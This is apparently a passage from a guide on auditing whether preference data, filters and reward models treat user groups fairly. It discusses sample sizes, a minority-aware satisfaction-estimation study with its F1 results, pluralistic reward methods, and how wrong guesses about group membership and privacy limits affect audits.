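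Members of each group should then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The audit needs about 780 independent comparisons per group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate from 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That many may be impractical for a very small group, in which case the audit can detect only large differences.

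### When group membership is unknown

Many developers don't know which groups their users belong to, and asking about religion, health or sexuality can put people at risk. One option is to look for groups in people's behaviour. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) looked for groups in 1,300 emotional support conversations in which people rated the replies they received from one to five stars. They aimed to predict whether a rating would be high (four or five stars) or low.

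The minority group consisted of users who gave high ratings at most 60 per cent of the time, and it accounted for 18.6 per cent of conversations. These users were less satisfied but may have little else in common. The method trains one model for each group, assigns small clusters of users to whichever model predicts their conversations better, retrains both models, and repeats. The initial clusters come from the known groups, but later assignments don't use the group labels.

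The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's predictions of a rating that are correct with the share of examples with that rating that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows the score from always guessing the group's more common rating, calculated from the proportions in the full dataset. The other columns come from the validation set.

| Users and rating | One model | Two group models | Trivial rule |
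|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, low | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Minority, high | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Majority, low | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Majority, high | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A developer could thus get roughly the same large improvement for dissatisfied users by assuming that they are always dissatisfied. The two models do somewhat better than this assumption because they still identify some high ratings from the minority, but they became worse at identifying ratings that were unusual for a group. Results for minority subgroups of two to five users ranged from 0 to 1, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly for some of them.

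The group models also served as references in PPO training, which normally penalises a model for moving away from a single reference model. If that reference has mostly learned from the majority, the penalty pulls predictions for everyone toward the majority's pattern. Giving each group its own reference improved on ordinary PPO with two of three starting models and was slightly worse with the third.

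Developers can also preserve disagreement among raters without sorting people into groups. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a set of reward functions from comparisons without knowing who made them. If 10 per cent of raters prefer response B to response A, about a tenth of the reward functions should score B higher. Each function leads to a different model, so the developer still has to decide which model a user gets. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead aim for a single policy that reflects opinions in proportion to their share of the population. The 2026 conference version of their paper describes a setting that can also move the policy toward the response that beats every other in pairwise votes, if there is one.

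Guessing people's groups from their names or dialect can hide the disparities an audit is meant to find. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users, and a filter removes 40 per cent of its examples but only 20 per cent of everyone else's. If the guesses are right for 90 per cent of people in the group and 90 per cent of people outside it, half of those placed in the group don't belong there. The measured removal rates are then about 30 per cent for the group and 20 per cent for everyone else, which halves the apparent gap.

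It would be better to ask a few volunteers which groups they belong to, store their answers separately from their conversations, and use the answers only for the audit. Volunteers may differ from the rest of their group. Counts for very small groups could still identify someone, so developers should combine or withhold them.

If even this is too sensitive, a developer can still assign each rater a random code, calculate the removal rate for each code, and look for people who lose far more comparisons than average. If a filter removes a third of all comparisons but 48 of one person's 60, someone should read a sample of the discarded comparisons. The person may have been careless, or may have consistently wanted something that the reward model scores poorly.
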